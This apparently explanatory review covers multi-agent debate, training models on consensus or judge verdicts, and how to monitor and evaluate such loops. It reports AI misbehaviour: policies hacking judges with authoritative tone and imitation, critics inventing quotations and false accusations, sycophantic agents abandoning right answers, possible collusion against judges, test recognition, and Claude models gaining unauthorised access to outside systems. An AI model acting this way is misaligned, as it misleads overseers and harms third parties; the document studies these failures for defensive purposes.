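If a vote does as well as a discussion that uses more computing, the discussion has added nothing, but if the discussion does better, the extra computing may be the reason. *Debate or Vote* (2025) compared the answers of five-agent panels after discussion with a vote on the same agents' first answers. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's averages over the paper's two models and seven tasks, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, the panel after discussion 71.5%, and the vote 74.7%. After discussion, the panels did 4.5 points better than a single answer, but they would have done better still by voting on their first answers.

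Other published gains shrink in the same way. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine studies of multi-agent systems and found 123 comparisons in which the system beat a single answer and the study also reported a sampled baseline. In 53 of them, the system did not beat that baseline. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this proportion doesn't represent the whole literature.

A new experiment in the same paper tested Llama 3.1 8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Five agents scored 56.7% after three rounds of discussion, while a vote over 16 independent answers scored 58.1% with 29% fewer tokens. The interval for the difference runs from discussion scoring 6.5 points lower than voting to 3.5 points higher. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) similarly found, with 23 models, that three agents discussing for three rounds had no advantage over nine independent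 answers.

Some results favor discussion over voting. In *MADIAVE* (2025), GPT-4o had ten calls per item to infer attribute values that the input only implied. Discussion between two agents reached 87.9%, compared with 86.7% for a vote, though the two methods were matched on calls but not on tokens. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also reports a slight average lead for discussion, with many wins and losses that nearly cancelled out.

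### Counting corrections and corruptions

To see how wins and losses cancel, suppose five agents decide whether a customer who cancels 20 hours after booking gets a full refund. The company's policy allows full refunds within 24 hours of booking, so the right answer is yes. Two agents overlook the policy and answer no because the fare is non-refundable.

| Agent | Before discussion | After discussion | Change |
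|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | corruption |
| B | yes | no | corruption |
| C | yes | yes | none |
| D | no | yes | correction |
| E | no | no | none |

The panel's vote changes from 3–2 for the right answer to 3–2 for the wrong one. The final vote doesn't show that discussion helped D, and counting the changed answers wouldn't show whether each went from right to wrong or the reverse.

Let p be the share of agents that are right, c the chance that a wrong answer gets corrected and k the chance that a right answer gets corrupted. The expected change in one round is

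(1 − p)c − pk,

which is positive only if p is below c/(c + k). In the example c is 1/2 and k is 2/3, so discussion hurts any panel that starts above 43%, and this one started at 60%. If c were 20% and k only 5%, the threshold would be 80%. Accurate agents have more to lose from discussion because they have more right answers to corrupt.

The formula treats c and k as constant, but they depend on the other agents' answers. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that agents were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it.

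The same count can be made for whole panels. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) defines a collapse as a change from a correct first majority to a wrong final one. Three copies of GLM-4.6 began with correct majorities on 152 of 200 questions. Discussion collapsed 6 of these and corrected 5 of the other 48, so accuracy fell only from 76.0% to 75.5%.

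### Why panels give in

Wynn and colleagues built ten teams of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and compared each team's vote before discussion with its vote after two rounds. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, all ten teams got worse by 0.8 to 8.0 points. Seven got worse on MMLU and four on GSM8K. The team of one Llama and two Mistrals fell from 40.0% to 28.0% on MMLU. Across the study, agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and telling them that only correct answers would earn a payoff didn't help.

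Discussion helped some mixed teams. A team of one GPT-4o-mini and two Llamas rose from 88.4% to 92.8% accuracy on GSM8K, but GPT-4o-mini alone scored 93.2%. The discussion mostly made up for the accuracy lost by including weaker models in the vote.

*Debate or Vote* presents a theory in which discussion leaves expected accuracy unchanged, because right and wrong answers spread in proportion to how many agents hold them. In its experiments, however, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B agents fell over five rounds of discussion from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic questions and from 77.4% to 72.9% on GSM8K. It rose by about one percentage point on CommonsenseQA.

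One explanation is sycophancy, or agreeing for the sake of agreeing. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) studied panels of Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B over five rounds. They looked at questions where the agents initially disagreed and at least one was right. On CommonsenseQA, two Llamas failed to agree on the right answer in 86% of these cases, and three Llamas in 49%. How often an agent gave up a right answer correlated strongly (0.90) with how much it echoed its peers, as rated by a language-model grader. But the grader's instructions counted unreasoned changes towards a peer's answer as echoing, so the two measures partly overlap.

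Yao and colleagues also used prompts to make agents more or less agreeable. Panels did worst when every member was highly agreeable, and the best panels usually mixed agreeable and stubborn members. Du and colleagues had likewise found that prompts encouraging stubbornness led to longer debates and better answers.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated the effect of peers from the effect of a second look. Ten copies of a small model answered, revised twice and voted. In discussion they read each other's reasoning, in self-correction each reread only its own answer, and in a third condition they read reasoning about unrelated problems. The table gives accuracy in percent:

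| Model and task | One answer | Discussion | Self-correction | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 25.6 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| Ministral-3-8B, maths | 24.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 19.7 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hard MMLU subjects | 57.3 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B, hard MMLU subjects | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hard MMLU subjects | 46.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 |

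Self-correction scored higher than discussion in every row, although the differences for Llama were not statistically significant. Discussion also used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens. It more than doubled Qwen's maths score compared with a single answer, but self-correction raised that score further. Discussion may have done worse because agents saw at most 140 tokens of each peer's reasoning.

Bertalanič and Fortuna also report that at least one Ministral agent had the right answer to 81% of the MMLU questions, while the vote was right on 62%. They attribute the gap to conformity, but if ten agents guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 94% of the time.

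Discussion did much better in Li and colleagues' larger study. Across 14 models and 6,925 debates on MMLU-Pro, they recorded 253 collapses. Keeping every panel's first vote would have prevented 251 of them but lost 804 corrections, so discussion raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points. The first vote used three calls and the full discussion used twelve, so the extra computation could account for the gain. In a follow-up with models in reasoning mode, private revision produced fewer correct answers than discussion, the opposite of Bertalanič and Fortuna's result with small models.

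How often agents revise their answers is a poor guide to how often a panel loses a correct majority. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers about equally often, but Llama panels lost 8.5% of their correct majorities and Sonnet panels 2.2%. Six Qwen models lost 25% on average, while the one DeepSeek model lost none. Loss rates measured on small models are therefore unlikely to carry over to the strongest current ones.

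### When discussion helps

According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, communication can help when the agents hold different evidence, when an outside check filters their revisions, or when different models make different errors.

In theory, discussion is most clearly useful when agents have different evidence, but they have to share it. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B, each of five agents saw the facts that favoured a wrong answer but only two of the six facts that favoured the right one. Discussion led to the right answer in 18.2% of cases, below the 25% expected from guessing, while one agent with all the facts was right in 92.5%. All five agents mentioned everything they alone knew in only 6% of cases. When the evidence fits into one prompt, it is better to put it all there.

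An outside check, such as a program that runs the proposed code, can reject changes that make a correct answer wrong and accept changes that fix a wrong one. In a small exploratory test on 80 Python tasks, discussion with such a check scored 8.7 points higher than a control in which agents read messages from other tasks, but the uncertainty interval for the difference just included zero.

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of initial majority votes that were wrong, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical agents. Wynn and colleagues' results suggest choosing models of similar ability, since a weak member can make a strong one perform worse. The mixed teams' average accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after one exchange and then stayed flat, so there is little reason to run more.

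Weighting votes by confidence could help if agents were surer of right answers than of wrong ones, because a confident, correct minority could then outweigh a hesitant majority. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, however, agents were extremely overconfident in every condition, and discussion made their confidence a worse guide to correctness. Before using confidence weights, a team should check on labelled questions that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

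### Training on the outcome of a discussion

A discussion becomes a self-improvement loop when its result is used to train the agents. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), three copies of a model discuss a question for two rounds. The method treats responses that reach the majority's final answer as good examples and the rest as bad ones, without anyone supplying the correct answer. Samanta and colleagues compared training the model to imitate the majority's responses, rewarding it for matching the majority's answer, and training it to prefer majority responses over minority ones.

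The experiments used four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Preference learning usually worked best. On the competition problems in MATH, it raised Llama-8B's accuracy from 22.9% to 46.0% when the model answered alone and from 32.8% to 59.7% in discussion. Imitation was less reliable. On GSM8K, it lowered the same model's accuracy from 57.9% to 42.1% alone and from 74.0% to 66.3% in discussion.

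When the consensus is wrong, the same procedure trains the model toward the error. If two copies answer 366 and one correctly answers 356, training makes the response that led to 356 less likely. The next panel will probably agree on 366 more readily, which would count as progress on a measure of agreement. Samanta and colleagues report that self-consistency rose by up to 27.6 points, but this is an improvement only where the answers were also right. They warn that aggregating poor reasoning can compound its errors.

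Yet some large gains came from panels that were usually wrong. Llama-3B panels scored 21.6% on MathQA before training and 64.0% after it. Consensus labels that inaccurate can't have taught the model much mathematics. Training may instead have helped it reach and state answers it could already work out, especially as responses were limited to 256 tokens. However, Samanta and colleagues report that the improvements persisted without the limit. A team using this method needs held-out questions with known answers, and should measure accuracy separately on questions where the first panel agreed on a wrong answer.

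If known answers are also available for training, they can replace the consensus as the basis for reward. In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) have a model write several solutions to a maths problem, show it two of them, and reward both its first attempts and its later answer when they are correct. A model that follows a wrong majority therefore loses reward. The researchers report that the trained model does better both alone and in discussion, but the method works only where a program can check the answer.

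### Panels of models as evaluators

A panel of models that scores attacks or grades answers can also either vote immediately or discuss first. Most of the experiments above had models answer questions rather than judge outputs, so they only indirectly support the earlier advice to collect each model's verdict separately.

Discussion can remove the disagreement that helps an evaluator spot doubtful answers. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's MMLU-Pro test, all panel members ended up agreeing on the same wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. An evaluator who relies on split votes to choose cases for human review will miss these unanimous errors.

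In their analysis of self-debate, Liu and colleagues give a formula for how much a panel's votes are worth when its members make similar errors. N votes with correlation ρ count as roughly

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.7, and at 0.8 they count as 1.2. Discussion tends to raise the correlation because the judges read the same arguments.

Disagreement in a debate transcript does not prove that the agents scrutinized the answers. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had panels that included GPT-5.6 models discuss 50 opinion questions. Agents reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions, compared with 10% to 19% under hostile ones. But their final choices matched their first ones in 92% to 97% of comparisons. These questions have no right answers, so keeping an answer was not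 necessarily a mistake. Still, the result shows that a prompt can produce visible disagreement without changing many verdicts.

If a team still wants its judges to confer, it can test the panel on labelled outputs and count how many verdicts discussion corrects and how many it makes wrong. The panel's verdicts after discussion should also be more accurate than a vote of independent judges that uses as many tokens. A safety evaluation should keep separate counts for harmful and harmless outputs, because discussion can make the panel miss more real failures and still raise its overall accuracy if it removes enough false alarms.

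## Training a model on a judge's verdict, with and without an opponent

Training a model to match its own panel's consensus can teach it the panel's mistakes, and training it to win a judge's approval can teach it to exploit the judge's mistakes. Developers still train models on a judge's approval because many tasks, such as summarising long documents or doing open-ended research, have no answer key. Irving and colleagues designed debate for this kind of training.

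### How a verdict becomes a reward

One cycle of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) typically works like this:

1. The policy, which is the model in training, writes several answers to the same question.
2. The judge reads each answer and scores it, usually without a reference answer.
3. The training algorithm compares each score with the average for that question and changes the policy's weights to make the higher-scoring answers more likely.
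4. The updated policy answers new questions. The judge's weights usually stay fixed.

Suppose the policy writes four answers to a maths problem and only one is right. If the judge passes the right answer and one of the wrong ones, training makes both more likely. The policy then writes more answers like the wrong one, and if the judge passes those too, training makes them more likely still.

The sign of judge hacking is a rising reward while accuracy stalls or falls and the judge's verdicts agree less with the truth. Here is an invented example with 100 solutions:

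| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions that the judge accepts | 63 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Wrong solutions that the judge accepts | 5 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Average reward | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.72 | 0.33 |

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a judge that is always right and about 0 for one that guesses. Let TP and FP be the numbers of correct and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and TN and FN the numbers of wrong and correct ones that it rejects. Then

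MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B to answer grade-school maths questions, using the model's own verdicts on its answers as the reward. The answer format suppressed written reasoning, which kept accuracy low. The share of answers that the model accepted as judge rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy went from 21% to 20%. When Zhou rewarded answers that matched the known solution, accuracy rose by 3 points and acceptance was no longer inflated, so the judge's reward caused the inflation, not the training method.

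If a is the policy's accuracy, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the truth is

(1 − a)·FPR − a·(1 − TPR),

which can't exceed 1 − a. A policy that is right 95% of the time can therefore inflate its score by at most 5 points. When Zhou let the model reason in writing, it started at 84% accuracy and the gap was only 9 points. Judge hacking has the most room on tasks that the policy mostly fails.

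### A solver and a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether an opponent helps. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with frozen weights. The problems resembled those in the AIME math competition, and the judge could solve about 66% of them itself. The policy started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model was judging a stronger one.

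The policy played both solver and critic. The solver wrote a solution, and the critic replied to it in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The policy could reason privately before either turn. The judge then read the exchange and decided whether the solver's final answer was correct.

Kenton and colleagues sampled eight verdicts for each exchange. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share, so six verdicts for the solver gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In these runs, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy and the judge's errors. They also trained a solver directly on the correct answers, as an approximate upper limit.

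| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, solver alone | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge, solver and critic | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Correct answers | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Debate recovered 45% of the gap. This share is its gain over the solver alone divided by the gain from using correct answers, or (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) using unrounded figures. The share is sensitive to small changes in these figures, and would be 23% if debate's true peak were at the lower end of its interval and the other two figures were exact. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9%, but note that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

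The difference after the peak matters more. The solver trained alone lost accuracy while its reward kept rising, and the judge's MCC fell steadily. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak and the MCC held up for much longer. On a task without known answers, a developer can't see the peak and stop training there, so it is safer if accuracy levels off than if it collapses.

Part of this difference could come from slower learning. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs to keep training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. A solver that learns more slowly may take longer to find the judge's weaknesses, so training one without an opponent at the lower rate would be a useful control. When they played earlier and later versions against each other, neither role clearly improved after about 40% of the training. Accuracy held up after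 that point, which is some evidence that slow learning isn't the whole explanation.

In the transcripts, the solver trained without a critic learned to write in an authoritative tone and to add text that imitated the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such imitation. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the solver still took mathematical shortcuts but did not show the same hacking behaviour. The critic pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but also quibbled over the wording of the problems. Its standard prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but it rarely did so by the end of training because it was rewarded only for rejections.

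### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. A solver trained without a critic then hacked the judge sooner. Adding a critic kept the verdicts more reliable, and letting the solver rebut the critique helped further. With the rebuttal, accuracy was nearly as high as the normal judge's with one critique. The rebuttal showed no advantage with the normal judge, whose verdicts had already stayed reliable.

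Although accuracy improved, the debates themselves got worse, and much of what the judge read was misleading. The critic invented quotations, falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem and put its claims in capitals, and the weak judge was easily swayed. The solver also used capitals and made accusations in its rebuttals.

In another test, the prompt told the solver to give wrong answers. Accuracy started much lower but recovered to about the usual peak, both with and without a critic, so the recovery doesn't depend on an opponent. Debate again produced a higher peak and a more reliable judge. In other runs with the weak judge, the prompts told both the solver and the critic to mislead. The solver recovered, but the critic kept fabricating errors because that still won verdicts. Kenton and colleagues call the test relatively mild. A model can learn to ignore an instruction in its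 prompt more easily than it might unlearn a goal from earlier training.

### What didn't help

Kenton and colleagues tried several other ways to reduce judge hacking:

- Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking, because the judge's preference depended on more than correctness.
- Making the solver write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and made the later decline faster.
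- Allowing the debate to end in a draw did no better than training the solver alone.
- Using a critic with frozen weights also did no better, which suggests that the critic has to learn along with the solver.

The evidence on frozen critics is mixed. Kenton and colleagues cite an experiment that imitated training by generating many candidate turns and keeping the best. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little more.

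They also trained the critic using the correct answers, with the solver frozen. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but it improved slowly when its reward depended on persuading the judge of the correct verdict. Elasky and colleagues did not study training, but a developer can check their two conditions for a useful debate before paying for a training run. The critic must outperform the judge, and the judge must test the critic's objections. Kenton and colleagues' result suggests that even a knowledgeable critic may have trouble conveying what it knows.

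### When the critic hacks the judge

Debate reduced hacking by the solver but gave the critic an incentive to hack the judge too. In early runs without word limits, the critic came to write much longer replies and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

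A 150-word limit stopped the critic from winning by length, but a subtle error may take more words than that to explain. Even with the limit, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, though the solver's accuracy stayed stable.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a lying critic as long as it makes the solver's first answer better, because they keep only that answer after training. This is reasonable if only the answers matter. But the same weights play both solver and critic, so the finished model has also made false objections during training. Its accuracy on maths problems can't show whether that affects its behaviour elsewhere.

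The judge's job is also clearer in mathematics than in the tasks for which developers most need this method. A persuasive but wrong argument about a value judgement may be much harder to detect than a wrong calculation. The experiment also scored only the final answer, so a solver could reach the right answer through bad reasoning. The method assumes that both players try to win, but Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that models that were already misaligned could collude to fool the judge.

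### An experiment where hacking got worse

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, the solver became more accurate, but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections and hacking got worse. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. Accuracy can still rise under such a judge, because training compares solutions to the same problem. If the judge accepts 20% of the correct solutions and 5% of the wrong ones, the correct ones get a higher reward on average.

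The policy in that experiment, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already solve most of the problems, which came from the relatively easy MATH dataset. Its reasoning was limited to 768 tokens, which Kenton and colleagues think was meant to leave it room to improve. Their own policy had room to improve in both roles without such a limit. They also used more capable models and harder problems, and trained all of the model's weights. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. But as in the other experiment, Kenton and colleagues' critics came to dominate, until the researchers limited the length of the critiques.

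### Earlier debate training

Debate training had produced an encouraging result before these two experiments. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained Llama 3 8B to argue for assigned answers to questions about short stories. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could see only the passages that the debaters quoted. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, but training a consultant, which argued without an opponent, brought no such gain.

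Most of the benefit of debate came from showing the judge both sides, and refutation seems to have added little. Across all stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate, 75% after reading two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments, and 68% with one consultant. Debates with a single turn, in which neither side could reply, worked as well as debates with two.

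The opponent seemed to affect what the models learned. By the end of training, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story, while consultants tended to quote fewer and repeat themselves. Arnesen and colleagues then tested both with a second judge, GPT-4o, which had not been used in training. The correlation between win rates with the two judges was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, so the consultants had probably learned tricks that worked mainly on the judge used in training.

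This experiment tested whether debates helped a judge choose between two given answers. Kenton and colleagues tested whether training improved the policy's own answers, which is closer to how a developer would use RLAIF.

### What sets the pace of hacking

Kenton and colleagues say that judge hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. The cause could be the gap between the two models or the judge's own weakness. Wang (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* The study trained two small Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school maths against eight frozen judges, in 12 combinations.

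Wang measured how far each judge had been fooled as

(FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀),

where FPR₀ is the judge's false positive rate before training. The measure is 0 at the start and reaches 1 when the judge accepts every wrong answer.

If the gap sets the pace, a judge should last longer the further it is ahead of the policy. One pair of combinations contradicts this:

| | 0.5B policy, 3B judge | 1.5B policy, 7B judge |
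|---|---|---|
| Judge's size relative to the policy | 6.3 times | 4.9 times |
| Steps until the measure reached 0.5 | 26 | 90 |
| Average over steps 101 to 150 | 0.82 | 0.41 |

The 3B judge was further ahead of its policy but was fooled 3.5 times sooner. A second pair, also chosen in advance, showed the same pattern. Across all 12 combinations, policies fooled a judge less severely if it started out better at scoring correct answers above wrong ones (correlation −0.69). The correlation with the judge's lead over its policy was weaker and statistically unclear. Twelve combinations were too few to formally separate the two explanations, and neither clearly predicted how soon hacking began.

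Size alone doesn't reliably predict how hard a judge is to fool. Within each model family the larger judge was harder to fool, but judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families reached 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85 on the measure. It makes more sense to choose a judge by its accuracy on the policy's own answers than by its size.

None of the 12 combinations raised average held-out accuracy by more than 4 points at any stage. With the weakest judges, accuracy fell sharply, in one case from 33% to 2%. Rewarding correct answers directly raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points but did not clearly improve the smaller one's, so the judges don't fully explain the smaller policy's results.

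These results may not carry over to Kenton and colleagues' setting. Wang's models were small, and the judges gave one-word verdicts without reasoning. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did. An AI model also did all the computation and prepared the manuscript, which Wang reports checking.

The way a judge works can matter as much as which model it is. Zhou first asked the judge to recompute the problem while looking at the proposed solution, and it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the solution, it accepted 1.2%. If the judge's answer is independent and it accepts only an exact match, its false positive rate can't exceed its error rate on those problems. The method therefore suits questions that the judge can solve and whose answers can be compared exactly. It protects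 much less against wrong answers to problems beyond the judge's ability.

### Which errors the policy finds first

Judges often have several known weaknesses, and a policy may never find some of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict that the policy will first exploit the one with the highest exposure:

exposure = N × p × FPR.

A pattern earns about N × p × FPR rewards per training step, where N is the number of answers per step, p is the share of the policy's answers that contain the pattern, and FPR (the false positive rate) is how often the judge accepts those answers. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of answers and is accepted 30% of the time earns about 3 rewards per step. One that appears in 0.3% of answers and is accepted 90% of the time earns about 0.7. The policy should therefore exploit the more common pattern first, even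 though the judge rejects it more often.

Lyu and colleagues compared this prediction with 36 training runs against seven judges. In the 12 runs where hacking occurred, the first pattern that the policy exploited always had the highest exposure, but it had the highest false positive rate in only 6.

All the hacking happened on hard problems. The training algorithm, GRPO, measures each reward against the others for the same problem. In a group of eight answers of which the judge accepts a share q, an accepted answer's weight in training is

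√(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

If the judge accepts one answer in a group of eight, that answer has a weight of about 2.5. If it accepts six, each has a weight of about 0.5. On a hard problem, an answer that exploits the judge may be the only one accepted, so training reinforces it strongly.

The predictions cover only patterns that someone has already listed. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 kinds of obviously empty or manipulative answer. Their 1.5-billion-parameter policy almost never produced these naturally, so they had to add examples to its earlier training before it exploited any of them. In Wang's experiment, the policies fooled the judges with ordinary, fluent solutions that contained a mistake, such as one wrong sum at the end. An audit of known patterns would miss these solutions. High exposure also predicts only which pattern comes first, and in several runs that pattern later gave way to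 another that the judge accepted more often.

### What to monitor

A developer needs a fixed set of questions with known answers that are hidden from both the policy and the judge. At regular intervals, the current policy answers the questions, the judge scores its responses, and the developer compares the verdicts with the known answers.

| Measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Judge's acceptance rate minus accuracy | It grows |
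| Share of wrong answers that the judge accepts | It rises, which suggests that the solver is exploiting the judge |
| Share of correct answers that the judge rejects | It rises, which suggests that the critic is |
| TPR − FPR, or the MCC | It falls |
| Length of the texts | Critiques grow or the judge's assessments shrink |

The question set has to be large enough to produce many wrong answers. With 200 wrong answers, the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate extends up to 7 percentage points either way. A policy that is 75% accurate needs about 800 questions to produce 200 wrong answers.

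A rising reward on new questions doesn't show that a model's answers are improving. Kenton and colleagues found that the gap between the reward on training questions and on held-out ones was much smaller when the reward came from a judge than when it was based on the correct answers. They suggest that a judge makes similar errors from one question to the next, so a trick learned on some questions works on others.

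Accuracy during training can also mislead. In one of Wang's combinations, the accuracy of the answers sampled for training rose from 51% to 74%, but when the model gave its most likely answer to held-out problems, accuracy never rose by more than 3 points. The model had mostly learned to give its most likely answer more consistently. Accuracy checks should therefore use the same sampling settings throughout, preferably the ones planned for deployment.

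A second judge not used in training can expose tricks that work on only one model, as GPT-4o did with the consultants, but it can miss errors that judges share. Zhou had judges from three model families score the wrong answers of a policy that had learned to hack its reward, and all three accepted 55% of them.

For tasks without clear answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger judge's verdicts in place of known correct answers. But a stronger judge may not be enough, as Wang cites a study in which policies scored well with one partly because their outputs were adversarial. People should therefore read a random sample of highly rewarded answers at each check.

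If the warning signs appear, blocking the exploit may only delay the problem briefly. When Lyu and colleagues reran two training runs with the first exploited pattern blocked, the policy began exploiting another within 10 to 20 steps of the point where the first had appeared. It is safer to return to a version of the model from before the judge's error rates rose, and to fix the judge or change the reward before training continues.

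## How to judge a safety evaluation built from these loops

If a developer reports that an auditor model ran 1,000 tests on a new chatbot and a judge model found no serious failures, the chatbot may be safe. The result could also mean that the auditor wrote easy tests, the judge missed failures, the chatbot recognised the tests, or the developer had trained the chatbot on them beforehand. A reader should check for each of these problems before deciding how much to trust the result.

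### Who wrote, answered and graded the tests

If the auditor, target and judge all come from one model family, the judge may score text like its own too leniently, which is called self-preference. The models may also share errors, so that the auditor never tests for a weakness the target has, or the judge accepts a mistake it would have made itself.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could often tell their own text from other text. Models that became better at this through fine-tuning also favoured their own text more. These models are old and were rating quality rather than safety, so the size of the effect in a current safety audit is uncertain. In an audit, the bias would lower the judge's true positive rate on replies from its own model family.

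Shared errors are harder to avoid because models from different companies also make them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but the errors of large, accurate models were highly correlated even across companies. The wrong answers that all three of Zhou's judges accepted fit this pattern.

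An evaluator can estimate how many failures an evaluation has missed by running it with models from two different families. Suppose an auditor and judge from one family find 40 kinds of failure, a pair from another family finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second pair found 24 of the first pair's 40 failures, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the failures that exist, there are 50 in total. The two pairs found 46 between them, so they missed four. This estimate assumes that the pairs miss failures independently. If they share blind spots, their lists overlap more and the estimate is too low, which makes the evaluation look more complete than it is.

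*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticizes Anthropic's system card for that model, a document describing the model's tests and their results. It argues that the evaluators came largely from the same model family as the model they tested, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. This argument doesn't establish how many failures the evaluators missed. To measure that, people would have to label a sample of replies, including ones the evaluators passed.

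### What finding nothing shows

If tests are drawn at random from real uses of a model, and the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. With no failures in 1,000 tests, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 0.3%. At that rate, 10 million uses would produce about 30,000 failures. Lowering the limit to one failure in 10 million uses would take about 30 million tests without a failure.

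The limit is higher if the judge misses failures, and doubles to 0.6% if it catches only half of them. The limit is also higher if the tests are similar. If the 1,000 replies come from 50 scenarios, and each scenario always produces the same outcome, there are effectively only 50 tests and the limit is about 6%.

The rule doesn't apply to a directed search. Suppose the travel company's chatbot reveals other people's bookings only when a customer writes in Welsh. A generator that writes 100,000 attacks in English will find nothing, but the chatbot could fail on every message in Welsh. The attacks weren't drawn at random from customers' messages, so the number of attacks tried doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate in use.

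A directed search can still be more informative than random sampling, because it concentrates on inputs that are likely to cause failures. Its value depends on how often it finds a failure that exists, which an evaluator can estimate by running it on models with planted flaws. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that the chatbot has a certain flaw. If the search finds planted flaws of that kind 90% of the time and finds none in the chatbot, the chance falls to 2.4%. If it finds planted flaws only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to 15%.

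A first search for security incidents can miss some, as Anthropic's did. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, the company disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

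Finding all four incidents again is only a small test of the search. Even if the four were a random sample, a search that catches only 47% of such incidents would find all four 5% of the time. The test is weaker still because they weren't a random sample: Anthropic already knew what they looked like when it designed the wider search.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from each test by estimating how close it came to failing. A query's elicitation probability is the share of replies that show the unwanted behaviour, measured by sending the query many times. A query that produces this behaviour once in 10,000 attempts will usually look safe if it is tested only once. But if a million users each send a query with a one-in-a-million chance of producing it, the chance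 that it happens at least once is 63%.

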